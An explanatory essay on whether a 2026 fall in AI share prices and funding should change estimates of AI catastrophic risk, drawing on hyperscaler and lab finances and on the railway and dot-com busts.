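# Whether an AI Investment Bust Should Lower Estimates of AI Catastrophic Risk

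## What is an AI investment bust, and why might it matter for catastrophic risk?

In the autumn of 2026, shares in AI companies and their suppliers fell sharply while AI systems kept getting more capable. It is not obvious that people who worry AI could cause a catastrophe should take the fall as good news, even though advanced AI is expensive to build and funding for it suddenly looked less certain.

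An AI investment bust is a lasting fall in funding for AI and in its capital spending (capex), which is money spent on long-lived assets, in this case mainly chips, data centres and power supply. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, put the capital spending of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at over $210 billion for the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Catastrophic risk means the chance that AI causes mass death, a permanent loss of human control or harm on a similar scale. A bust might matter for this risk because less money should mean slower AI progress, and slower progress might mean less danger.

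### Four events that go by one name

Economists call it a bubble when an asset's price is far above what its long-run earnings can justify. Nobody can observe this directly because future earnings are unknown, so people who say the AI bubble has burst usually mean a more visible event. They could mean at least four different events, any of which can happen without the others.

A valuation crash is a large, lasting fall in the market price of AI companies and their suppliers. It makes shareholders poorer, but it does not by itself shut down chips or reduce a company's cash, and a company that pays for its data centres out of other profits can keep building. Nor does a crash prove that the earlier price was a mistake. Suppose a company will be worth $100 billion if AI is an ordinary useful technology and $1,100 billion if AI transforms the economy, and investors give the transformation a 10%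 chance. A fair price is then $200 billion. If bad news cuts the chance to 5%, the fair price falls by a quarter, to $150 billion, even though investors were reasonable both before and after the news. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar point in October 2025, writing that a price that includes some chance of enormous success also has a long way to fall, and that AI could still transform the world after what everyone at the time called the bursting of the bubble.

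Companies can also cut capital spending without a crash. A shortage of electricity, or a law against new data centres, would stop construction however eager investors were. A similar but smaller case occurred in October 2026, when Microsoft lowered its planned spending by $5 billion because, as Fitzgerald reports, outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Investors may even welcome a cut, since money not spent on chips remains available to shareholders.

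A bust could also mean the failure of particular companies. The neoclouds, newer firms such as CoreWeave that rent out AI chips and rely heavily on borrowing, would be in trouble if rental prices fell. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, describes a different weakness at the AI developer Anthropic, which has promised to pay for billions of dollars' worth of computing while its customers can leave whenever they like. But some failures are a by-product of progress in AI. *The prospect of an AI winter*, a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, judged it fairly likely that investors were overrating companies that build products on other firms' general-purpose models. The post argued that if those companies disappointed, it might be because better general models had made their products pointless.

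An AI winter, the most drastic of the four, is a period of years in which funding for AI research and interest in it collapse, as happened in the mid-1970s and again from the late 1980s. The 2023 post defines a winter as a fall of at least half in yearly global AI investment, so lost enthusiasm alone does not qualify. The post gives the example of self-driving cars, which disappointed people and lost public interest, yet over $12 billion went into the field in 2021, more than the yearly average of the preceding decade. A winter can also happen without a stock market crash. In the mid-1970s, governments paid for most AI research, so there were hardly any AI shares to crash.

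These events are easy to confuse. Remmelt Ellen (2024), in *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts*, gave a chance of over 80% that within five years AI investment and AI share prices would both fall a long way and stay down for at least three months, and called this an AI winter. The two historical winters lasted about six years each. Ellen, a critic of the AI companies who wants to see them restricted, later added that a large reduction looks very different when it starts from a much higher level of investment. The 2026 figures support this. If the four big spenders halved their spending, they would still spend about $105 billion a quarter, compared with roughly $114 billion a quarter a year earlier. If those four are a fair stand-in for the whole industry, which is a crude assumption, a fall big enough to count as a winter would return spending to about its level in autumn 2025, which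 nobody considered a winter.

### Has it burst? Two tests

Mowshowitz's proposed test, also from October 2025, is a 20% fall in the Nasdaq that lasts six months. The Nasdaq is a US share index weighted heavily towards technology companies. He put the chance of such a fall within the next few years at about 25%, and noted that the wider market had done the same as recently as 2022 and about five times in half a century. Anyone can check whether such a fall has happened, but the index measures only prices, and it also falls for reasons that have little to do with AI, such as a rise in interest rates.

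Ellen (2025), in *Who wants to bet me $25k at 1:7 odds*, admitted that a crash was hard to define and considered several possible thresholds, including a 40% fall in venture capital for AI start-ups, a 30% fall in chatbot subscriptions, and data-centre firms being unable to cover their debts. In the discussion that followed, he settled on a broad fall in investment in AI companies, in customer spending on them, or in both. He considered share prices a poor guide because they can drop without much change in actual investment. Another participant suggested excluding any crash that merely followed the rest of the market down. Ellen declined because he was looking for a moment when AI companies would be weak enough for campaigners to restrict them, whatever the cause. The cause matters a great deal, however, to someone using a crash as evidence about AI.

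The outcome of the bet shows how much the definition of a crash matters. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* (Ellen and Abramovitch, 2025), Ellen staked $5,000 against $25,000 from Marcus Abramovitch, a trader and forecaster. Ellen would win if two of three conditions were met by the end of 2026: OpenAI's annual revenue was below $1.6 billion, Anthropic's was below $400 million, and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sold less than $8.5 billion of data-centre products in a quarter. They chose these measures because the figures were public. But all three track sales, and Ellen thought a crash was more likely in investment, with subscriptions mostly holding up. Early in 2026, a commenter on the LessWrong copy of the bet pointed out that Ellen could no longer win, since OpenAI had taken in $13.1 billion in 2025 and both developers had already passed their thresholds for 2026.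 Abramovitch asked for payment, months before the large falls in share prices that autumn.

By the terms of the bet, there was no crash in 2026. By Mowshowitz's test, it is too early to say. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Nasdaq entered a correction, conventionally a 10% fall from its peak, in early November, so a deeper fall could not have lasted six months before May 2027. Anyone who plans to lower a risk estimate "if the bubble bursts" has to decide what would count as a burst. A fall in investment is a better choice than a fall in share prices, because AI developers need chips, electricity and staff, and share prices are only one influence on how much of these they can buy.

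### How money becomes capability

Hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon, pay for much of the AI infrastructure with profits from their other businesses. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell shares, borrow, and charge customers. A crash affects companies that depend on outside funding sooner, though how soon depends on their reserves. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it, against roughly $800 billion of commitments to buy computing. It could operate for a good while without new investors, but it would need a lot more revenue or fundraising to meet all those commitments.

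The companies then spend the money on chips and on the data centres and power supply that the chips need. Construction takes time, so spending less today means less new capacity later. The chips already in place remain. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts* expected that if cloud customers rented fewer chips, Google, Microsoft and Amazon would use the spare ones for their own projects or for developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI.

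Developers use the computing power mainly to run experiments that look for better methods, to train large models, and to run finished models for users, whose payments help fund the next round of development. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, estimated that most of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 probably went to research, experimental runs and unreleased models, rather than to the final training of models that the company released.

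A shortage of money changes how AI companies divide their spending as well as how much they spend. *Finance and AI Timelines*, a 2025 post, argues that in a bear market, a long period of falling share prices, investors would insist on profits, and companies would move people and resources out of the race towards human-level AI and into products that sell. Progress could then slow even if nobody cancelled a data centre. However, Mowshowitz describes the core of Anthropic's business plan as having AI improve AI, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if it does not manage this. A company that believes this has reason to cut almost anything else before it cuts that work.

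### What a risk estimate measures

A catastrophic-risk estimate is the probability someone assigns to an AI catastrophe within a stated period. It is a judgement, since there are no past AI catastrophes to count. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A warning like this would need a probability and a period to be an estimate.

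Forecasters often estimate the risk of AI catastrophe by combining their timelines, or when they expect transformative AI to arrive, with how likely its arrival is to end in catastrophe. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. If *a* is the chance that it arrives in a given year, and *c* is the chance of catastrophe if it arrives in that year, then the risk over a period is the sum of *a* × *c* for every year in the period. This leaves out disasters that weaker systems might cause. Risk by a date is the sum up to that date, and total risk here is the sum through 2100.

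A bust can lower near-term risk without lowering total risk, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose there is a 50% chance that transformative AI arrives by 2035, a 90% chance that it arrives by 2100, and a 10% chance of catastrophe whenever it arrives. The risk of catastrophe is then 5% by 2035 and 9% in total. If a bust cuts the chance of arrival by 2035 to 30% but leaves the chance by 2100 unchanged, risk by 2035 falls to 3%, while total risk stays at 9% because the danger has only moved to later years. A delay changes total risk only if it pushes arrival beyond 2100 or changes the chance of catastrophe. If people use the extra years well and that chance drops to 8%, total risk falls to 7.2%. If the bust instead wrecks safety work and the chance rises to 12%, total risk rises to 10.8%, even though risk by 2035 is 3.6%, still below the original 5%.

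Some forecasters do hold views like this. Ellen wrote, in the same 2024 comment that predicted the crash, that within 20 years technology companies could set society on a path to the extinction of all current life. *The prospect of an AI winter* says that a winter caused by technical obstacles would be welcome because humanity seems quite unprepared for transformative AI. But it gives only a 5% chance of a winter by 2030 and a more than 50% chance of transformative AI by 2040.

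### Money as an input and money as an indicator

In October 2025 a participant in the Effective Altruism Forum asked whether a burst bubble would change people's minds about the near-term arrival of artificial general intelligence, roughly what this discussion calls transformative AI. One reply pointed out that this raised two questions. The first is about the input effect of a bust, meaning what it does to AI progress. With less finance, developers can afford fewer chips and people, and progress slows whatever the technology is capable of. The second is about the indicator effect, meaning how much a bust should change an observer's mind. If well-informed investors pull out, they may have learned that AI is less promising than it looked.

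The two can differ a lot in size, depending on the bust's cause. The reply listed several triggers that would reveal little about AI models, such as export controls on rare earths or trouble at TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker. The triggers in autumn 2026 were mixed. Stanciuc links the November fall to voters who backed limits on data centres. Such limits could remove a good deal of computing power, but they are almost no evidence about what AI can do. In December, AP's *Nvidia and other AI stocks drag down Wall Street* (2026) reported doubts about whether AI could earn enough to justify the spending, made worse by news that OpenAI was behind on its revenue targets. Those doubts bear more directly on the technology, though they may partly reflect competition. On the day shares in OpenAI's suppliers and backers fell, Anthropic's shares briefly reached their highest price since the company's stock-market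 debut.

The same reply argued that if a collapse in AI investment is a reason to expect transformative AI later, then the boom was a reason to expect it sooner, so someone who ignored the boom cannot consistently treat a bust as evidence. It also expressed uncertainty about whether market moves should count for more than direct evidence of what AI models can do. The person who had asked the question thought that most of the money was going into data centres and saleable products, and was not sure that basic research had become any easier to fund. If transformative AI needs ideas that present-day models lack, then the boom was buying less progress towards it than total investment suggests, and a bust would slow that progress less.

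Whether a bust should lower an estimate of catastrophic risk therefore depends on a chain of questions:

1. Does a fall in share prices lead companies to cut the spending that trains models?
2. If they do cut it, how much computing power do they still have?
3. Can AI keep improving on that computing power, through better methods?
4. Does the bust reveal anything about the limits of AI that tests of the models do not?
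5. If transformative AI does come later, are people better prepared for it by then, or has the bust also taken away the money and political attention that preparation needs?

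## Does a fall in AI share prices cut the spending that trains models?

A lower share price takes no cash from a company, so it can reduce spending only indirectly, by making the next fundraising harder or by prompting the owners to tell the company to stop building. How quickly either happens depends on who is paying for the chips. By early December 2026, the fall in AI shares had not led to a cut in total AI capital spending, but some of the weaker companies were struggling to raise money.

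### What a lower share price changes

The main link between share prices and spending is the cost of capital, the yearly return that lenders and investors require. Suppose a data centre costs $1 billion and will earn $90 million a year after running costs and the loss of value as the chips age. A company that borrows the money at 7% pays $70 million a year in interest and keeps $20 million. At 10% it would lose $10 million a year, so it would not build, even though the chips and models are as good as before.

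Selling shares works in a similar way. If investors value a developer at $100 billion before it raises $10 billion, the new investors get about 9% of it. If they value it at $50 billion, the new investors get about 17% for the same $10 billion. The existing owners can accept the smaller stake, raise less, or wait for a better price, and only the last two reduce spending.

Falling share prices do not make borrowing more expensive for everyone. On 5 November 2026, when the S&P 500 index of large US companies lost 4.4%, the yield on ten-year US government debt also fell, from 4.90% to 4.84%, as Stanciuc reports. A very safe company can sometimes borrow more cheaply during a share crash, while a risky one pays more because its lenders have less protection against losses. A general rise in interest rates is harder to avoid. The investor Ruchir Sharma argued in *Foreign Affairs* in October that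 rising bond yields might finally end the AI boom. 虎嗅网's *谁会刺破AI泡沫？* (2026) is a Chinese translation of the essay.

### Hyperscalers and their shrinking spare cash

Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta have mostly paid for their data centres with their own cash. Microsoft's operations brought in almost $183 billion of cash in its latest fiscal year, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*. Customers keep paying for office software and cloud storage when the share price falls, so a company like this can keep spending through a crash for as long as its shareholders allow it.

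But the four companies have much less spare cash than they used to. Free cash flow is the cash a business generates minus its capital spending. Fitzgerald calculates that the four companies' combined free cash flow was about $62 billion over the year to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter, it was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta.

The four companies plan to spend more anyway. Their combined guidance for 2026 is $720–740 billion. For 2027, Alphabet expects its capital spending to "increase significantly" and Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more". Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely. That would be about $270 billion more than in 2026, an increase of over four times the four companies' free cash flow in the past year. Unless their income from operations grows very fast, they will have to borrow part of the money, which will give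 lenders an influence over the spending that they have not had before.

Shareholders may also ask for the money back. On 14 September, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower model development, Nvidia fell by more than 3% and several other chipmakers by 5% or more, while Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta rose. In *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026), Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, explains the split by saying that if AI progress slows, the hyperscalers can stop adding capacity and collect the returns on what they already have, as Amazon did when it built fewer warehouses after the pandemic. Their profits could keep rising while their chip suppliers suffer.

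Companies could make a cut of this kind without anyone being in financial trouble. So far, investors have hinted at one and the companies have declined to make it. Kitson (2026), in *Wall Street jitters deepen on doubts over AI spending*, reports that Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon each signalled continued spending in the last week of October, while investors sold their shares.

Contracts also make it hard to cut spending quickly. Alphabet ended the third quarter with $924 billion of future purchase commitments, plus $152 billion of leases and other obligations that had not yet started. 金融界's *五大科技巨头承诺未来数年数据中心等领域投入超3万亿美元* (2026) puts the total for Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle at over $3 trillion. Meta's share is above $800 billion, and Alphabet's is nearly eight times what it was a year before. An AI program wrote the article, but its figure for Alphabet matches what the company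 told investors.

Alphabet's purchase commitments alone equal four to five years of its capital spending at the 2026 rate, though the comparison is rough because the commitments cover energy and inventory as well as equipment. Meta will own a fifth of two data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas totalling $41 billion, and has agreed to rent the facilities from 2028 and 2029. It can try to renegotiate, but a fall in its share price in 2026 would not release it from the rent due in 2029.

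### Companies that build with borrowed money

Neoclouds have no such profits. CoreWeave plans capital spending of $37–39 billion in 2026 on revenue of about $13 billion, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026). Its net interest expense in the third quarter was $846 million, or 23% of its revenue. Because its planned capital spending is nearly three times its revenue, CoreWeave has to persuade investors or lenders to fund the difference every few months.

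Lenders look mainly at a neocloud's contracts. CoreWeave has about $132.5 billion of orders, and a lender that trusts the customers can keep lending against those orders even while the shares fall. But unsecured debt gives the lender no claim on particular chips or contracts if the borrower fails, so it depends on confidence in the company as a whole. In November CoreWeave raised its revenue forecast and ruled out new unsecured debt for the time being (Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*).

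CoreWeave's customers are filling some of the funding gap by paying in advance. *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026), an industry newsletter article, reports that the company expects $9 billion of these payments. They keep construction going when lenders hesitate, but they also make CoreWeave's building programme increasingly dependent on the finances of its customers, which include OpenAI.

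Oracle, an old and profitable software company, has put itself in a similar position. It is spending on AI data centres faster than its business generates cash, according to Ehsan's *Oracle's $40 Billion Financing Plan Signals Risk as Debt Costs Rise* (2026). On 4 December its shares fell to their lowest price in more than three years, The Straits Times reported in *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026). If the hyperscalers start borrowing heavily too, Oracle and the neoclouds will compete with much safer borrowers for loans.

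If a crash in share prices cuts AI spending, these companies will probably be the first to spend less. But they account for a small part of the total. CoreWeave's planned capital spending for 2026 is about 5% of what the four big hyperscalers intend to spend.

### Labs and circular financing

OpenAI and Anthropic, the leading independent labs, have no older business to live on. They need either rapidly growing sales or new investors.

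OpenAI has had trouble with both revenue and fundraising. Its annualised revenue, meaning recent sales scaled up to a full year, was about $50 billion at the end of November. *Nvidia, OpenAI earnings revelations send tech stocks lower* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the company had expected nearly 20% more. Fortune, citing the same Wall Street Journal report as Deutscher, wrote in December that annualised revenue had hardly changed in two months. OpenAI has also reportedly cut its target for the current funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and lowered the valuation it is seeking to $1.25 trillion.

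A lower valuation is a less serious problem than a shortage of buyers. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, raising $20 billion dilutes the existing owners' stake by less than 2%, and at half that valuation by only about 3%. But if OpenAI raises $20 billion instead of $30 billion, it has $10 billion less to spend on computing, whatever the share price.

Anthropic's finances are stronger for now. Fortune reported in November that the company's securities filing showed third-quarter revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. The net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was a non-cash accounting charge on convertible notes. Anthropic's cash reserves would cover operating losses of that size for decades, but not its future spending commitments. Those total about $895 billion, roughly 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, and are mostly for computing and infrastructure.

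Anthropic's suppliers rely on its purchase commitments when they decide what to build and how much to borrow. A hyperscaler such as Alphabet can afford to honour its commitments, so they delay a cut in spending, but a lab's commitments delay a cut only until the lab runs short of money. After that, they may make the cut worse, because a lab that could not reduce its bill gradually has to default or renegotiate all at once, leaving its suppliers with debts for data centres that nobody is paying to use.

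Circular financing, in which suppliers invest in their own customers, makes a fall in share prices more dangerous. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a lab. The lab spends the money renting computing power from a cloud company, which spends $6 billion of it on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker then reports $6 billion of sales that it funded itself. While prices are rising, these sales lift the chipmaker's shares, its stake in the lab gains value, and it invests again. In a bust, the chipmaker invests less, the lab rents less computing power, and the chipmaker's sales and shares fall, which leads it to cut investment further.

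Sharma argues in his essay that this practice has inflated big technology companies' revenue. He also expects leases and other obligations that do not appear as ordinary debt to add about $3 trillion over the next ten years.

However, a falling share price reverses the loop only if the supplier also runs short of money or becomes less willing to spend it. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Selloff Deepens as CEO Exit Raises Questions Over AI Spending* (2026) reports that investors had begun to worry about this at Nvidia by late November, though not because the company was short of money. Its quarterly revenue had doubled in a year to $115.8 billion, and its board had authorised another $227 billion of share buybacks. Bomey's *Stocks sink as Jensen Huang sugar high fades* (2026) reports that the rating agency S&P Global said it might lower Nvidia's credit rating because of concerns about the board's independence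 and the company's reliance on one person. Even so, a supplier with that much cash can keep supporting its customers through a long slump in its share price, though this would be much harder if its sales slumped too.

Hyperscalers' profits and firm purchase commitments delay a spending cut, while heavy debt and circular financing speed it up. I think circular financing is the hardest of these to estimate from outside, because nobody publishes how much of the industry's demand would disappear if suppliers stopped funding it.

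### Can shares crash without investment falling?

Before the current fall, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, wrote in *AI stocks could crash* (2024) that he expected a crash to slow AI modestly by reducing the available capital. Todd thought start-ups with no revenue yet would be among the most likely to fail. A reader replied that a burst AI bubble might slow AI much more than the dot-com crash slowed the internet, because AI progress depends on exponentially growing investment.

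Todd agreed that a large and lasting fall in computing investment would slow AI a lot. But he thought shares could crash without investment falling much, since the hyperscalers' revenues are not very cyclical. In the same comment, he conceded that this had seemed more plausible when he wrote the post. Since then, debt was funding much more of the computing, and the hyperscalers' capital spending had grown a lot relative to their revenues.

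In 2026, operating cash still pays for most of the hyperscalers' building, but so little is left over that they could not increase their spending by another third without much higher income or a lot of borrowing. Todd's original argument therefore better explains why spending might hold steady after a crash than why it would keep growing at the recent rate. Three recent crashes give some idea of how spending responds in practice.

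### 2022: Nvidia falls 60% while OpenAI trains GPT-4

Todd reports that Nvidia's shares fell by 60% in 2022. Falls of this size are fairly common for Nvidia. Todd estimated from option prices that, even if markets were efficient, the shares had about a 15% chance of losing more than half their value in any one year.

The 2022 fall in share prices had little to do with AI. Interest rates were rising and demand for gaming chips had slumped, while Nvidia's sales to data centres grew by about 40% in the fiscal year that ended in January 2023. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, in the middle of the decline, and released it the following March. It was a large improvement on the company's earlier models.

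Most spending held up too. Alphabet's capital spending rose from about $25 billion in 2021 to about $31 billion in 2022, and Meta's rose from about $19 billion to about $32 billion. But Meta's shares lost nearly two-thirds of their value in 2022, and the company then cut its capital spending to about $28 billion in 2023, even though Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes and could have ignored other shareholders. Meta's capital spending passed its 2022 level in 2024.

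What happened in 2022 is a limited guide to the effect of a fall in share prices now. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later said that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train, which a backer like Microsoft could afford in any market. The industry now spends over $200 billion a quarter, so it is far more exposed if investors change their minds.

### China, 2026: a 40% fall

China's crash was steeper than anything in the United States. *In China, the AI bubble has already burst* (2026), a late-October Reuters analysis in The Straits Times, reports that the STAR50, an index of leading AI and chip companies, fell 40% in less than four months and lost about $480 billion in value. Reuters found no obvious trigger. Traders mentioned high prices, tax bills and the threat that the US or other countries would ban Chinese equipment from their data centres.

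The fall mostly reversed a recent rise. The index had gained about 75% between April and June, according to *China's Equity Market Plunges 40% As Chipmakers Lose Half Their Value* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). An index that rises 75% and then falls 40% ends up 5% above where it started, so Chinese technology shares were roughly back at their early spring level. They were still expensive after the crash, with the STAR50 at around 100 times its companies' yearly earnings, compared with 30 times for the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies on the US exchange.

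At such prices, a Chinese company that can sell shares still gets a lot of money for them, but finding buyers is difficult. Reuters expected the losses to slow fundraising by technology companies, and Hong Hao, a fund manager in Hong Kong, thought they would stop many companies from listing. The AI developer Z.AI still raised $5 billion in mid-September, about ten weeks after the index peaked. Fewer listings are a reason to expect lower spending later, but they are not evidence that Chinese AI companies have already bought fewer chips.

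Users did not lose interest either. Sharma's essay, published in the middle of the crash, describes Chinese models as cheaper than the leading American ones, close to them in performance and increasingly popular. It also notes that China invests far less in AI than the US does. Because Chinese companies already manage with less money, their crash is a weaker test of what would happen if American spending collapsed.

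### The United States, September to December 2026

The American sell-off came in several waves with different causes. The Nasdaq recovered from the September scare about a slowdown and set a record in early October. By mid-October, data-centre and cloud shares were falling again after a downgrade by Barclays (Kobie 2026, *Data centre and cloud shares slide amid AI gloom*).

| Date in 2026 | What happened to prices | Reported causes | Source |
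|---|---|---|---|
| 14 September | Main US chip index down almost 6% in the morning | Calls for slower AI development; dearer oil; higher interest rates | Roytburg |
| 30 October | S&P 500 down 1.8%, Nasdaq down 2.9% | Big companies' AI spending; a weak forecast from Intel | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| 5 November | S&P 500 down 4.4% to 7,354, Nasdaq down 5.5% to 24,315 | Votes for limits on data centres | Stanciuc |
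| 25 November | Nvidia more than $2 trillion below its October peak | Turmoil over its chief executive; doubts about AI spending; inflation | Bomey |
| 4 December | S&P 500 down 1.5% to 7,297, Nasdaq down 2.4% to 24,187 | Nvidia's late accounts; OpenAI's missed sales targets | The Straits Times |

Stanciuc's figures imply that the Nasdaq's October record was about 27,600, so on 4 December it was roughly 12% below its peak. That is well short of the 20% fall that Mowshowitz's test requires. Some companies' shares fell much further than the index. Between the end of October and 20 November, Nvidia lost more than 29%, and the neoclouds Nebius and Iren fell by more than 35% over a similar period.

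Much of Nvidia's trouble was specific to the company. Jensen Huang, its founder and chief executive, resigned on 12 November, days after the board opened an investigation into reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted him. The board later reinstated him. Reuters reported that the US securities regulator was examining possible accounting issues, and in December Nvidia filed its quarterly accounts late. None of this is evidence that AI has stopped improving, or even that customers want fewer chips. Shares in Broadcom, which helps Google develop its own AI chips, rose 6% in November while Nvidia's fell.

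The doubts about OpenAI's sales are more relevant. On 4 December, CoreWeave fell 12%, and Nebius and Iren each fell 11%, but Anthropic ended the day 4% higher. Deutscher suggests investors may have seen OpenAI's smaller funding round as good for Anthropic.

Capabilities kept advancing throughout. The September fall began after Amodei called for a slowdown in response to alarming demonstrations of what AI models could do in cybersecurity. Investors sold chip shares that day partly because the models were worryingly capable, rather than disappointing.

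### Has anyone cut spending?

Total spending has not fallen. The four big hyperscalers spent 22% more in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. Their full-year guidance slipped from $720–745 billion in July to $720–740 billion in October because of late deliveries to Microsoft, but they plan to spend more in 2027.

Most of this evidence predates the worst of the sell-off. The third quarter ended in September, and the hyperscalers gave their guidance before the fall of 5 November. Nvidia issued its forecast later, in mid-November, predicting revenue of about $130 billion for its current quarter, 12% more than in the previous quarter. But that forecast mostly reflects earlier orders, so it doesn't rule out that some customers have since changed their minds.

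The supply of new money has shrunk for companies that depend on it. OpenAI is trying to raise a third less than it planned, CoreWeave has stopped taking on unsecured debt, and Chinese companies are finding it harder to list their shares. If these problems last, they will probably hurt the neoclouds' building plans for 2027 first, and then the labs' contracts for computing. The hyperscalers matter most because of their size. Their next quarterly results, due around the end of January 2027, will be the first good evidence of whether the autumn's fall in share prices has changed what they plan to build.

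## What happened to railways, the internet and AI research after earlier busts?

Companies can keep building for a year or more after their shares fall, so it is too early in autumn 2026 to tell where AI investment will settle. The older busts, however, are over. The Economist's *What if the AI bubble bursts* compares AI with the usual precedents: the British railway mania of the 1840s, the dot-com crash, and the accompanying fibre-optic boom. AI research has also had two busts of its own. In all these cases, people later used the technology far more than at the height of the boom. New investment usually took much longer to recover, and in American telecoms it has never returned to its peak.

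### British railways after 1845

Britain had about 2,000 miles of railway in 1843, and the established lines were paying rising dividends. Investors rushed to fund new ones. A railway company needed Parliament's permission to force landowners to sell, so the mileage Parliament authorised each year shows how ambitious the plans were. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who studies technology manias, collected the yearly figures in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010).

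| Year | Miles authorised | Investment (£ million) | Miles open | Revenue (£ million) | Revenue per mile (£) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1844 | 805 | 5.0 | 2,148 | 5.0 | 2,328 |
| 1845 | 2,700 | 13.1 | 2,441 | 6.1 | 2,499 |
| 1846 | 4,538 | 30.0 | 3,036 | 7.5 | 2,470 |
| 1847 | 1,354 | 43.9 | 3,945 | 8.4 | 2,129 |
| 1850 | 8 | 13.1 | 6,621 | 12.7 | 1,918 |

Railway share prices peaked in the summer of 1845 and had fallen by 64% by the end of 1849, according to the index used in Odlyzko's *The Railway Mania* (2012). Campbell's separate weekly index of the established lines, in *Cross-Section of a 'Bubble'* (2010), had fallen by 58% by the end of 1850. It dropped by 18.5% in less than four months, then held steady throughout 1846. By late that year an investor could easily have thought that the worst was over, but prices then slid for four years.

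Meanwhile, construction spending more than tripled. It peaked in 1847, two years after share prices did, at 7.3% of Britain's GDP. (The spending that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan for 2026 is between 2% and 3% of American GDP.) The way people paid for railway shares explains much of the delay. In *Charles Mackay's own extraordinary popular delusions and the Railway Mania* (2012), Odlyzko describes a typical share with a face value of £20. The buyer paid £1 at first and the rest when the company asked for it, so the company could demand the other £19 even after the share price had collapsed. The purchase commitments of today's hyperscalers could similarly keep construction going.

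The history website Railway Mania reports that many schemes failed because many shareholders could not pay. By the early 1850s, companies had built only about half the mileage Parliament had approved. But they often finished lines already under construction because, as Odlyzko explains, shareholders preferred a small return to none.

Railway use kept growing. Total revenue doubled between 1845 and 1850, but the network grew even faster, so revenue per mile fell and did not return to its 1845 level until 1856. Shareholders' returns took longer to recover. Odlyzko found in *The railway mania of the 1860s and financial innovation* (2024) that ordinary railway shares paid an average dividend of 1.83% in 1850 and still only 3.06% in 1858, about what a safe government bond paid. Large-scale building resumed in the 1860s, nearly 20 years after the crash, when another mania expanded the network from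 about 10,000 miles to about 15,000 before ending in a crash as well.

Historians disagree about what the fall in prices meant. Odlyzko argues that investors ignored good evidence that there would not be enough passengers and freight. Campbell compared railways with other companies in each of 417 weeks and found that railway shares were not unusually expensive, given their dividends, growth and risk. But this result depends on counting dividend growth that had not yet happened. When Campbell used only current dividends and risk, railways looked overpriced for 31 to 110 weeks, depending on the method.

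A third explanation is that shares in a new technology can fall because the technology succeeds. Once the whole economy depends on it, investors can no longer avoid its risks by owning other assets, so they pay less for its shares. Campbell and Turner (2010), in *‘The Greatest Bubble in History’*, tested this idea on daily prices and found little evidence for it. None of these explanations requires that trains had stopped improving or that the public had lost interest in them.

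The railway boom of the 1830s ended better. Share prices slumped after a financial panic in 1836, but investment kept rising, from £3.3 million that year to £11 million in 1839. Odlyzko (2010), in *This time is different*, calls the episode "wildly speculative" but says it made money for its investors. People who had called it a failed bubble in 1837 were proved wrong within a few years.

### Telecoms and the internet after 2000

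The Nasdaq fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002, and did not pass its 2000 peak until 2015. American venture capital investment dropped from about $100 billion in 2000 to about $20 billion in 2003. Many internet start-ups closed. Amazon's shares lost more than 90% of their value, although its sales grew every year.

The companies that built the networks had spent far more than the start-ups that used them. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) dates the network companies' boom to 1997 and attributes it to changes in technology and regulation. The figures below combine capital spending from USTelecom's *2023 Broadband Capex Report* (2024) with estimates of internet traffic from Odlyzko's *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth*.

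| Year | Capital spending by US broadband providers ($ billion) | Traffic on US internet backbones in December (terabytes a month) |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 71.8 | 5,000–8,000 |
| 1999 | 91.8 | 10,000–16,000 |
| 2000 | 118.1 | 20,000–35,000 |
| 2001 | 111.5 | 40,000–70,000 |
| 2002 | 72.0 | 80,000–140,000 |

As with the railways, spending lagged behind share prices. The Nasdaq had lost half its value by the end of 2000, but the network companies cut their capital spending by only 6% in 2001. They then cut it by 35% in 2002 and again in 2003, to $57 billion, which was less than half the peak and close to what they had spent in 1996. If AI spending follows the same pattern, reassuring investment plans in January 2027 would not rule out a large cut in 2028.

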